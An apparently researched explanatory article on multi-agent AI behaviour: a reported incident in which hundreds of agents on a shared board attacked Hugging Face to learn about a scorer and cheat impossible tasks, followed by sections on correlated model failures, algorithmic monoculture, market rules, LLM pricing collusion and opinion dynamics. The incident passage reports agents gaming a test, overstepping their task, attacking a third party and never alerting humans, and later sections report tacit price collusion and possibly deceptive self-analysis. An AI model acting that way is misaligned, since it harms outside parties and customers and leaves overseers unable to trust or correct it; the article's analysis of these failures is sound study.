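The board changed what the agents could do, partly by keeping knowledge available after the agent that found it was gone. When an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived, the founder of the board sent it a file of findings, and the newcomer took over the work. It then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. The investigators believe that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could probably not have reached alone.

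Some agents near the end of their budgets also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing the test, so that the others could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding, whereas visibility lowered contributions in the public-goods games. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This may explain the difference, but the investigators' task did not include finding out whether it does.

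About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them reported a first success against Hugging Face and another confirmed it. The share then rose quickly to over 90%.

Nobody had instructed the agents to carry out the attack. Their prompts told them to solve each task by one specified method, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Perhaps 30–40% of the tasks were impossible by the specified method. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and they had come to believe that the scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that understanding the scorer seems to have been a stronger motive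 than stealing the answers.

The investigators base this partly on the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An AI system tagged 97 of them as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several motives. When the system had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check the tags in detail and found these two motives hard to separate.

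OpenAI did not use a scorer that read the records. The agents feared one because they had inferred its existence from a research paper about the test, and messages on the board presented it to newcomers as established. Without such a scorer, the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they had already obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents who shared the error instead went looking for information they did not need.

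Conflicting writes were also a problem on the board. Agents had developed conventions for protecting shared files, such as posting HOLD to ask others to leave something alone. Unlike a lock built into the system, a HOLD works only if other agents respect it, and one agent that posted a HOLD found its repository overwritten anyway. Another announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. At least 19 agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, though at least one acted on a signature without checking it.

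Some agents did respect such signals. One asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the email was never sent. But such restraint was rare. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but continued, partly because its peers were doing it. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

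Agents with impossible tasks would probably have looked for ways to cheat even without the shared board, as many did before they found it. But without it, it is hard to see how 700 of them could have attacked the same company together. The joint attack depended on both the board and agents inclined to use it for an attack.

*The agents, they just want to talk* describes a small experiment, inspired by the incident, in which snats gave five GPT-5.6 agents a shared folder and a common pool of tokens, but no messaging tool. The agents soon noticed one another and exchanged notes, though the idea of writing notes came from the prompt, which had told them to leave "observations, questions, or useful updates" in the folder. In a second version, each agent had to sign its entries in a single file. The agents then found that they could take tokens from others by name, and one took 1,750 from another.

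### One model behind many agents

About 95% of the agents on the OpenAI board ran the same internal research model, and most or all of the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. A shared base model is easy to overlook because agents exchange nothing through it. Two agents that share no files, tools or messages may still fail on the same day because they misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

Suppose N agents each fail with probability p, and let r be the correlation between the failures of any two of them. At r = 0 the failures are independent, and at r = 1 the agents all fail together or not at all. The average number of failures is Np whatever r is, but the variance, the average squared distance from that mean, depends heavily on r:

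Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

This follows from adding the variances of the individual agents, which total Np(1 − p), to the covariances of all ordered pairs of agents. There are N(N − 1) such pairs, and each contributes r × p(1 − p).

With 100 agents and p = 0.1, an average of 10 agents fail. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the number of failures typically is from 10.

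| Correlation r | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 17.9 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 98.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 276.3 | 16.6 |
| 1 | 900 | 30 |

At a correlation of r = 0.3, if one agent has failed, the chance that any other agent has failed too is 37% instead of 10%. A hidden flaw that shows up on one day in ten could produce this correlation. On most days, four or five of 100 agents would fail, but on days when the flaw appeared, about 59 would. If failures were independent, more than 20 agents would fail on fewer than one day in a thousand. A developer who tested single agents would measure the same 10% failure rate whether or not failures were correlated.

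When agents' failures are correlated, adding more agents does little to reduce the variation in the share that fails. With 1,000 independent agents, that share typically varies by about one percentage point. With a correlation of r = 0.3, it varies by more than 16 points, almost as much as with 100 agents.

### Do different models fail differently?

A developer can try to reduce r by mixing models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and models picked wrong ones at random, the figure would be 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors,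 even when their companies and architectures differed.

The 60% measures how often models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer, whereas r measures whether they tend to be wrong on the same occasions. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so even people who had studied separately would agree on them more often than chance. Still, the finding suggests that using models from several companies gives less protection than it appears to. Suppose 50 of the 100 agents use one model and 50 use another, with r = 0.3 within each half. The standard deviation would fall from 16.6 to 11.9 if errors were uncorrelated between the halves, but only to 15.2 if the correlation between them were 0.2.

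Correlated errors matter especially when one agent checks another. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse them, although the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose record it was reading, and they could not rule out that its analysis was slanted or even deceptive. A different model might not have done better, and without a comparison it is unclear how much of the problem came from using the same one.

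### Algorithmic monoculture and its advantages

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The obvious danger is that a flaw in the algorithm affects all of them at once, much as one disease can destroy a whole region's crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that monoculture can cause harm even without such a failure, and even if the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

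Consider two firms that each hire one of three applicants, of whom two are good and one is bad. The firms choose one after the other. A human recruiter ranks the bad applicant first 10% of the time, second 30% and last 60%. If each firm has its own recruiter and their errors are independent, the firm that chooses first hires the bad applicant 10% of the time. If it hires a good one, the other firm hires the bad applicant 25% of the time, which is how often its recruiter ranks the bad applicant above the remaining good one. Overall, one of the firms hires the bad applicant 32.5% of the time.

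Suppose both firms instead use an algorithm that ranks the bad applicant first only 8% of the time and second 28%. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters at every place in the ranking. But the firms now hire the top two names on the same list, so they hire the bad applicant in 36% of cases. They have lost the second opinion that used to catch some of the errors. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the firms can be worse off together even when each does better for itself by choosing the algorithm, much as each driver in Braess's paradox does better by taking the new link.

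Sharing an algorithm can also harm applicants. If ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified people, independently of one another, almost nobody is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same algorithm on the same application, one qualified person in ten is rejected by all of them. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues call this "outcome homogenisation" in *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022). An AI agent applying on its user's behalf could also be rejected everywhere if the agents assessing its applications all run the same model.

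On the other hand, copies of a model may coordinate more easily. In the games of Cobben and colleagues, pairs of the same model did better than pairs of different models. In the naming game, groups agreed on the letter A because each copy was already inclined to pick it. On the OpenAI board, newcomers quickly understood how to post, and two agents seem to have independently invented personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other. The shared model may have helped, although the investigators did not test this.

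The correlation r in the formula applies to choices as well as failures. Suppose two agents must each pick one of two equally good options without communicating, and each picks either option half the time. They match with probability ½ + r/2, which is 50% for independent agents, 65% at r = 0.3 and 100% at r = 1. If they have to choose differently, as when they form blocs that compete for a limited resource, their chance of success falls from 50% for independent agents to 35% at r = 0.3 and zero at r = 1.

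Agents can match one another's choices to some extent without sharing a model. A written standard for dates or file formats lets agents with different models do this in the cases it covers, while their other errors stay as independent as before. The standard helps less in situations that nobody foresaw, where agents that think alike match one another's choices more easily but are worse at catching one another's mistakes.

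## Markets and the effect of trading rules

Trading rules coordinate agents that may have nothing else in common. They determine who can make an offer and when, who sees it, and which offers lead to a trade. In a well-known economics experiment, the traders did not think at all, so these rules seemed to account for nearly all of the market's behaviour.

### Traders that bid at random

In a double auction, buyers call out bids (prices they offer to pay) and sellers call out asks (prices they would accept). Whenever a bid is at least as high as an ask, the buyer and seller trade. In laboratory versions, each buyer has a private value (what a unit is worth to it) and each seller has a private cost. A trade creates a gain equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price divides that gain between them. Allocative efficiency is the total gain from all trades as a percentage of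 the largest possible total.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that named random prices. Sunder (2022) describes the origin of the experiment in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*. In his course on program trading, six buyers and six sellers, mostly MBA students, traded at keyboards, and prices soon settled near the $82–86 that economic theory predicted. He and Gode then filled the same market with 12 copies of a one-line program. As a seller, it asked a random price between its cost and $200, and as a buyer, it bid a random price between zero and its value. The programs had no memory and did not try to earn more. The only restriction was that they could not propose a price that would lose them money. Efficiency was about 99%, practically the same as for the students, and Gode and Sunder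 spent months looking for a bug that would explain it.

Suppose three buyers value a unit at 100, 80 and 40, and three sellers have costs of 20, 50 and 90. The total gain is largest when the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers, which gives 180 − 70 = 110. The third pair should not trade, because the unit would cost 90 and be worth only 40. The equilibrium price range is 50 to 80, because at any price between these only the first two buyers and the first two sellers want to trade.

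In the next case, a randomly chosen buyer and seller meet. Each names a random price as in the experiment, with a maximum of 100, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. Random pairs keep meeting until no profitable trade is left.

| Who trades | Total gain | Efficiency | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first two buyers and the first two sellers | 110 | 100% | 80% |
| Two pairs, including either the third buyer or the third seller | 70 | 64% | 14% |
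| Everybody | 60 | 55% | 6% |

The average efficiency is 92%. Without the no-loss rule, random traders would continue until everybody had traded, so efficiency would always be 55%.

Sunder lists three causes of inefficiency: traders make trades that lose money, they miss profitable trades, or a high-cost seller or low-value buyer takes the place of a better one. The no-loss rule prevents losing trades, and repeated bidding prevents missed ones. Worse traders can still displace better ones, but this is uncommon because the buyer with a value of 40 can never bid more than 40 and the seller with a cost of 90 can never ask less than 90. An open auction makes it even harder for such traders to trade, because it matches the highest bid with the lowest ask. In a simple mathematical model Sunder describes, the expected efficiency of random traders never falls below about 80%.

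### What the no-loss rule leaves open

Gode and Sunder concluded that the auction's efficiency derives "largely from its structure, independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning". That conclusion depends on whether the no-loss rule counts as part of the structure. Sunder considers the rule almost indistinguishable from the budget limits that markets impose on traders. However, an exchange can refuse an order that a buyer can't pay for, but it usually doesn't know what the unit is worth to that buyer. If the traders themselves avoid losses, the rule is part of how they behave, and replacing the agents could remove it.

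The result also depends on how often traders can bid. In Gode and Sunder's simulations, traders drew new random prices after each trade, a feature called resampling. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removed resampling and found that the no-loss rule was no longer enough to make the market efficient. Learning sharply improved efficiency without resampling, although it had slightly reduced it with resampling. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the original result and also found that it depended on an unnoticed assumption about the market's procedure.

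*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. Suppose six sellers each have a cost of 20 and four buyers each have a value of 100. Two sellers will be left without a buyer, so competition should push the price down to 20. With random traders, all four buyers eventually trade, and the market is perfectly efficient, with a total gain of 320. But no seller asks less than 20, so any variation in price raises the average above 20. If random pairs meet as before and trade halfway between the bid and the ask, the average price is 60. The sellers then receive half of the gains, when in equilibrium they would receive nothing.

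The lecture slides *Market-Based Systems* (Cliff, 2008) explain why the random traders' average price was close to equilibrium in the original experiment. This happens when the possible transaction prices are spread symmetrically around the equilibrium price, as they roughly were there. Cliff and Bruten therefore call the original results artefacts of the experimental set-up.

Zero-intelligence-plus (ZIP) traders are programs slightly smarter than random traders. Each adjusts its profit margin by a simple learning rule. A ZIP seller raises its margin when a unit sells for at least as much as it was asking, and lowers it when other sellers undercut it. Groups of ZIP traders behaved significantly more like human traders than groups of random traders did. Traders in these markets could thus realise most of the gains from trade without learning, but they needed some learning to find the equilibrium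 price.

### Language models under five trading rules

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, kept the traders the same and changed the rules. Four buyers had values of 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades with a total gain of 120, at prices between 65 and 70. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played 10 markets of five periods under each of these rules:

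- In a **call market**, everyone submits a sealed price, and the system matches the highest bids with the lowest asks.
- In a **posted-offer market**, sellers post fixed prices and buyers choose one or pass. In a **posted-bid market**, buyers post the prices.
- In Chupilkin's **continuous double auction**, agents arrive once per period in random order and either accept an existing offer, post their own or pass.
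- In **bilateral bargaining**, random pairs each exchange one proposal.

| Trading rule | Efficiency | Trades per period | Lowest and highest efficiency by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | 2.55 | 64% (Claude), 100% (Gemini) |
| Double auction | 71.5% | 2.42 | 35% (Gemini), 89% (GPT-5) |
| Posted offers | 66.5% | 1.52 | 55% (Claude), 75% (GPT-5) |
| Posted bids | 66.2% | 1.41 | 51% (Claude), 86% (GPT-5) |
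| Bargaining | 56.4% | 1.91 | 33% (Claude), 81% (Gemini) |

The trading rule also determined which side gained more. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted the prices, but 14.3% when buyers posted them. Chupilkin suggests that the side posting prices made its offers attractive enough to be accepted, and so gave most of the gains to the other side.

The best and worst rules differed by 32 percentage points when averaged over the models, and the best and worst models differed by 24 points when averaged over the rules. The effect of a rule also depended heavily on the model. Gemini did perfectly in the call market and worst of all in the double auction, while Claude did much better in the double auction than in the call market. A designer who picked a rule based on one model's results could make the market worse for another.

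The gap between the language models' 71.5% in the double auction and the random traders' 99% does not show that the models trade worse than chance, because the two experiments had different rules. Gode and Sunder's programs could keep bidding until they made a trade, whereas Chupilkin's agents had a single turn per period, so an agent that arrived first and posted a cautious offer could not improve it later. Chupilkin's prompt also told the agents not to trade at a loss, but the market did not enforce this.

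### The first offer to arrive

A call market collects all the offers before anyone trades, but on an ordinary shopping platform, offers arrive one by one and a buyer can accept the first. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated such a platform. Assistant agents acting for customers searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the service agents that represented these businesses, and paid for one of their offers. A purchase was useful only if it included every item and amenity the customer wanted.

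When the assistants received the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible consumer welfare. They did worse when they had to search on their own. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, welfare fell by 4% for GPT-4o, the least affected model. It fell by 44% for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, and by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many results they saw.

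Bansal and colleagues suspect that part of the reason is how the assistants treated early offers. Every model strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, while a business's position in the search results had little effect on the leading models' choices. The study reports a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, but the advantage was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 chose among contractors, taking the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A customer loses nothing by accepting the first offer if the later ones are no better, so these percentages show how rarely the agents waited, but not how much they lost by not waiting.

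On such a platform, a business may gain more by answering faster than by improving its food. The platform could prevent this by holding all offers for a minute and delivering them together, a structural change that would apply to every assistant. Users could instead tell their assistants to wait for several offers, but this changes the agents and would have to work for each model. Bansal and colleagues tested neither solution, and the models they used are now about a year old or older.

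### A town where prices hardly move

Most shops keep a price until somebody changes it, unlike random traders, who name a new price at every opportunity. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated a town with 100 language-model agents and 762 businesses, based on a district of Pokhara in Nepal. Agents work shifts, buy food and hold cash, and some own businesses and can set their prices and wages. The simulation records every payment, so researchers can trace money from tourists to shops and workers.

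The researchers compared two-week runs that had few tourists with runs that had many.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist arrivals per hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Business revenue, in rupees | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that made any sale | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per such business, in rupees | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid to agents, in rupees | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
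| Menu items whose price changed | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

Revenue rose because more businesses made sales and each of them sold more. The differences in wages and repricing were no larger than chance could explain. Nothing in the simulated town raised prices or wages automatically, and owners rarely raised them themselves. Agents called the price-setting tool only about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 tool calls. In a textbook market, such strong demand would push up prices, and owners would offer higher wages to attract workers.

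Money given directly to households did not circulate much either. When 20 randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 rupees, they still held about 97% of the money after 311 simulated hours. According to studies that Regmi and colleagues cite, people typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

Regmi and colleagues' experiments don't establish their conclusion that systems like this one concentrate windfalls at firms however capable the model is. They acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of sticky menus, which are part of the design, from the owners' neglect of the pricing tool. They also did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would be enough. When they replaced the main model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b, every outcome they compared changed, and median wealth fell by 23%. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable economic effect, though only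 six pairs of runs tested this. The study is a company preprint about a single town. Both models are small, so more capable owners might well react to a full restaurant.

### Agents that stop bidding against each other

Markets can also divide a shared resource such as network capacity. In the Kelly mechanism, each agent submits a payment and receives capacity in proportion to it, so an agent that submits 20% of the total payments gets 20% of the capacity. If no agent can influence the price, the capacity goes to those who value it most. However, a large agent can keep the price down by bidding less than the capacity is worth to it.

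Such selfish bidding can waste at most a quarter of the capacity's value, a price of anarchy of 4/3. The loss reaches this limit when, for example, one large agent values the whole capacity at 1 and a crowd of tiny agents would get only half as much value from it. The best allocation gives everything to the large agent, for a value of 1. But the tiny agents bid the price up to 0.5, and the large agent stops bidding once it has half the capacity, because buying more would raise the price of everything it buys. The large agent's half is then worth 0.5 and the crowd's half is worth 0.25, for a total of 0.75.

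Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested how Gemini Pro agents bid. Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round bid at the Nash equilibrium. In a prompt for ten rounds, the researchers then explained that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, they would keep their shares and pay less. They also advised agents to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. One agent given this prompt cut its bid from 0.5 to 0.1, reasoning that if its opponent did the same, each would earn 0.90 instead of 0.50.

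Yao and colleagues describe the outcome as close to the social optimum. But they assumed that the two agents value the capacity equally, and in that case selfish bidding wastes none of it. By bidding less, the agents only take revenue from the operator that sells the capacity. They also did not discover this cooperation themselves, because the prompt had explained both the idea and the strategy.

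The second game was Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the total determines the price. Yao and colleagues' two-player version has the same payoffs as a market where two sellers have no production costs and the price is 15 minus their total output. The agents began by producing the equilibrium quantity of 5 each and had reduced their output to 3.75 each by the fifth round.

| | Equilibrium | After five rounds |
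|---|---|---|
| Output per seller | 5 | 3.75 |
| Price | 5 | 7.5 |
| Profit per seller | 25 | 28.1 |
| Customers' gain | 50 | 28.1 |

The customers' gain is what the units are worth to them minus what they pay. The output of 3.75 is best for the two sellers together, but it lowers the customers' gain by 21.9 while the sellers gain only 6.25. The agents' cooperation therefore raises welfare only if the measure of welfare leaves out the customers.

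### Prices above the competitive level

Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without an agreement. It can last even if each seller cares only about its own profit, as the Cournot figures show. If one seller produces 3.75, the other can earn at most 31.6 in that round, by producing 5.625. That is 3.5 more than it would earn by cooperating. But if the first seller responds by returning to the equilibrium for good, the cheater then earns 25 a round, which is 3.1 less than it would earn by cooperating. Cheating is therefore unprofitable as long as the seller values each round at least 53% as much as the one before it.

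Yao and colleagues saw this kind of response when they forced one agent to raise its output to 5.625. The other agent retaliated by raising its own output to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first cut its output sharply. These agents had received hints about cooperation, but pricing programs can also learn such behaviour from their profits alone.

In a classic 2020 study, Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running score of how well each one works in each situation. The programs could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate. After a very long period of trial and error, they consistently charged more than the competitive price, here the Nash equilibrium price of a single round. Programs might also charge too much because they had failed to find a profitable price cut. To rule this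 out, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high level.

Language models do not need this long training. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market and told them to seek long-run profit. The prompts did not suggest collusion, but the agents quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level. Small, seemingly harmless changes in the prompts' wording affected how high the prices went. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they avoided price cuts partly to prevent a price war.

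Several features of a market affect how easily high prices last:

- **The number of sellers.** In the Cournot example, each round has to count for at least 53% as much as the last with two sellers, 64% with five and 75% with ten. The reason is that a seller with a small share of the market gains relatively more by expanding. Calvano and colleagues also found that adding sellers lowered the programs' profits, though prices stayed above the competitive level.
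- **How soon sellers notice a price cut.** If the other seller responds one round later, a cheater profits for two rounds instead of one. With two sellers, the threshold then rises from 53% to 73%.
- **What sellers can see.** In groups of more than two, Yao and colleagues' agents cooperated when they saw one another's individual actions. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically and did not reach the cooperative outcome.
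- **Differences between sellers.** Yao and colleagues' agents stopped cooperating abruptly once the gap between their valuations became large enough.
- **A known end.** An agent has no reason to fear retaliation after the last round. In one of Yao and colleagues' ten-round games, an agent raised its output to 4.5 in the ninth round and 5.25 in the tenth.

Posting every seller's price helps shoppers compare offers, but it also helps sellers notice and respond to competitors' price cuts. A platform could show prices to shoppers without giving sellers a live feed of them. This would slow sellers' responses only if they could not send their own agents to pose as shoppers.

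## Whether structure alone predicts the outcome

Many of the experiments so far kept the agents the same and changed only their surroundings, and the results often changed a great deal. Gode and Sunder's random traders even made a market efficient without wanting anything. It is tempting to conclude that anyone who wants to predict what a group of agents will do can study its structure and ignore what the agents are trying to achieve. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

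1. If the agents stay the same and the structure changes, the outcome changes.
2. A few numbers that describe the structure, such as the capacity ratio, are enough to forecast the outcome.
3. Therefore, a forecast can leave out the agents' goals.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Welfare in Ilami and Heydari's public-goods game fell by about 40% when agents could see one another's past contributions. But the goals stayed fixed in that experiment, so it cannot show whether they matter. Other experiments kept the structure fixed instead. Willis and colleagues gave three models the same games and instructions, and the welfare of the groups differed from model to model. The first premise is therefore no better a reason to ignore goals than their result is to ignore structure.

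The second premise is true less often than it seems. The capacity ratio at which Johnson's overloads disappeared depended on the size of the blocs his agents formed. The rule that cooperation spreads when b/c exceeds the number of neighbours holds only if players replace one another in a certain way. Each threshold applies to a particular kind of agent, and the formulas omit the kind of agent only because it was held constant.

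Some patterns arise without any goals, which one could also use to defend the conclusion. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by four fixed rules. The grid produces moving shapes called gliders, although no cell has an objective. According to the paper, however, cooperation and defection exist only where an agent could do better for itself by acting against the group. We might therefore predict that a group will settle on one word without asking what its members want, but we have to know what they want before we can blame an empty lake on free-riding.

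The paper also describes language-model agents as "disinterested" because they have nothing at stake. This matters more for using the agents to learn about people than for predicting the agents' own behaviour, since an agent that follows an instruction to maximise its points will compete for them even if it has no use for them.

### The same rule under two goals

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. The common-pool game of Willis and colleagues has four agents, 20 rounds and a stock of 16 units. Suppose the operator adds the hard limit discussed earlier, which caps each request at the restrained share. In one group, each agent wants to maximise its own harvest in the current round, while in another, all the agents want to maximise the group's total over the whole game and know how to do so.

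| What the agents want | Total harvest without a cap | Total harvest with a cap | Effect of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most for themselves this round | 16 | 160 | +144 |
| The highest group total over 20 rounds | 168 | 160 | −8 |

Without a cap, the first group takes everything in round one. The cap holds it to a sustainable 8 units a round. The second group would have held back anyway until the last round, when there is no longer any reason to save the remaining stock, and the cap prevents it from harvesting that stock.

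Both premises hold for the first group, because the cap changes the outcome and anyone who knows the cap can forecast the harvest. But the cap hurts the second group, although a researcher who had studied only the first would expect it to help.

Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. Let S be 1 if there is a cap and 0 if there isn't, and let G be 1 for the second goal and 0 for the first. The table is then the same as the equation

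Harvest = 16 + 144S + 152G − 152SG.

If every group in a study has the first goal, G is always 0 and the last two terms disappear. The forecast 16 + 144S will then be perfect, and no one could tell from the data that goals matter.

Braess's paradox is another case. The new link adds 15 minutes to each journey if each driver minimises their own travel time, but saves an average of 18 seconds if drivers minimise everyone's total travel time.

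An engineer can still reasonably ignore goals that don't vary. If every assistant using a service puts its own user first, and this is unlikely to change, the engineer will learn more from testing different caps than from imagining more generous assistants. The forecast still depends on the assumption that goals stay the same, so the engineer should check it again when users switch models or instructions.

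### A formula for 10,000 groups

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, tested how well a short formula can forecast a group's behaviour. They ran about 10,000 groups of language-model agents, usually with 32 agents over eight rounds. Each group discussed one question with two possible answers. Some questions were mathematics problems, and each agent had seen the worked solution to a different problem, so their expertise differed. Others were political statements to agree or disagree with, and each agent had the profile of a person with certain views and traits.

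A graph linked some pairs of agents as friendly and others as unfriendly. In every round, each agent read its neighbours' latest messages, sorted into a friendly and an unfriendly inbox. It then gave its opinion and wrote a short message with one supporting reason. Agents didn't remember earlier rounds. The main part of the study ran every combination of four small models, 60 questions and ten graphs four times, for a total of 9,600 groups.

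The formula adds up the neighbours' opinions and the agent's own leaning. Let s_j be neighbour j's current opinion, coded as +1 or −1. J_ij is +1 if agents i and j have a friendly link, −1 if the link is unfriendly and 0 if they have none. The leaning g_i is positive if agent i would tend towards +1 by itself. The chance that the agent's next opinion is +1 is

P = σ(β Σ_j J_ij s_j + g_i), where σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)).

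The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The coupling β measures how strongly the agent responds to its neighbours.

Suppose an agent has a leaning of −1, three friendly neighbours and one unfriendly neighbour, and all four neighbours hold +1. The sum over neighbours is 3 − 1 = 2. If β, which multiplies this sum, is 1, the total is 2 − 1 = 1 and the agent has a 73% chance of choosing +1. With the same neighbours and leaning but a β of 0.25, the total is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the chance falls to 38%. De Marzo and colleagues' formula for majority-following is a special case in which all agents are friendly with each other and none has a leaning.

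In this version, an unfriendly neighbour repels an agent exactly as strongly as a friendly one attracts it. El and colleagues also fitted a version with separate weights for the two kinds of neighbour. They call it the three-coupling rule because it has one effect for having any link, plus one each for friendly and unfriendly links. They used some of the questions to estimate the weights and to fit a way of predicting leanings from the text of the profile and the question, then tested the result on other questions.

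Agents usually keep their opinion from one round to the next, so a rule that always predicted "no change" would be right most of the time. To avoid rewarding this, El and colleagues averaged accuracy over four cases: agents that switch to +1, switch to −1, stay at +1 or stay at −1. The "no change" rule is right in two cases and wrong in the other two, so it scores 50%.

The three-coupling rule scored 75% to 86% when predicting one round ahead, depending on the model and the type of question. When given only the opinions from before the discussion, it scored 61% to 77% over the full eight rounds. On three families of graphs that it had not been fitted to, it scored 85% to 98% one round ahead for GPT-4o-mini, and 60% to 89% over full runs. When fitted to groups of 64 agents, half of them GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored 80% to 82% one round ahead, so the method can also work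 for larger models and mixed groups.

The fitted weights also help explain how the groups developed. Most groups started with weak opinions, which grew firmer over the rounds until many groups reached a consensus. When El and colleagues ran the fitted rule with different amounts of randomness, group opinion stayed near an even split if randomness was high but locked into one arrangement if it was low. Randomness in the real groups was low enough for them to lock in. Friendly neighbours also had much more influence than unfriendly ones, so there was little to keep two opposing camps apart.

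The direction in which opinions moved also depended on the question. On mathematics problems, groups with a wrong majority switched to the correct answer more often than groups with a correct majority switched to a wrong one, and neighbours with the correct answer had more influence than those with the wrong one. On political statements, three of the four models drifted towards the political right.

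### What the simpler rules reveal

El and colleagues compared their rule with several simpler rules. The table shows how well each predicted opinions one round ahead on new questions. "Leanings" uses only the agents' own leanings, and "group average" adds the average opinion of the whole group but ignores the graph.

| Model and type of question | Leanings | Group average | Graph, one coupling | Graph, three couplings |
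|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, political | 51% | 58% | 78% | 86% |
| Gemma, political | 61% | 68% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen, political | 49% | 65% | 65% | 81% |
| Llama, political | 48% | 55% | 54% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | 50% | 65% | 70% | 86% |
| Gemma, mathematics | 59% | 73% | 60% | 81% |
| Qwen, mathematics | 45% | 74% | 51% | 86% |
| Llama, mathematics | 50% | 65% | 51% | 77% |

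Leanings alone predict barely better than chance for every model except Gemma. This result is not evidence that agents' goals are unimportant, because a leaning towards one answer is not a goal, and El and colleagues never gave the agents different objectives. No agent gained anything from what the others believed, so there was no conflict of interest within the groups. The leanings are also estimated from text, perhaps poorly. A fixed leaning gives the same prediction in every round, so it can't capture when an agent will change its mind, and half of the score depends on predicting those changes.

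The fourth column is a harder test for the structural argument. With a single coupling, the rule uses exact information about which agents are linked and whether each link is friendly. It still did worse than the rule that ignores the graph in six of the eight rows, though two of those gaps are only about one percentage point.

The fitted weights explain why. In most of the groups, unfriendly neighbours attracted, only less strongly than friendly ones, whereas a single coupling always makes them repel. For Gemma on mathematics problems, a friendly neighbour had a weight of 1.25 and an unfriendly one 0.73. GPT-4o-mini was the only model that unfriendly neighbours clearly repelled, and only on political statements, where the weights were 3.00 and −0.47. A single coupling also gained the most over the group average on those statements.

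The same links were labelled "unfriendly" whichever model the agents used, but the models responded to the label differently. The graph became a good predictor only after El and colleagues had measured those responses, which are dispositions of the agents. The rule still worked when the researchers switched from one family of graphs to another, which is the setting swap described at the start. They did not test it with an agent swap, because they fitted new weights for each model.

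Over full runs, knowing the graph sometimes added very little. On mathematics problems, the three-coupling rule scored 68.5% for Gemma, and the group average scored 67.3%. For Llama, they scored 62.8% and 61.2%. The rule's advantage was much larger for GPT-4o-mini, at 68.2% compared with 55.2%.

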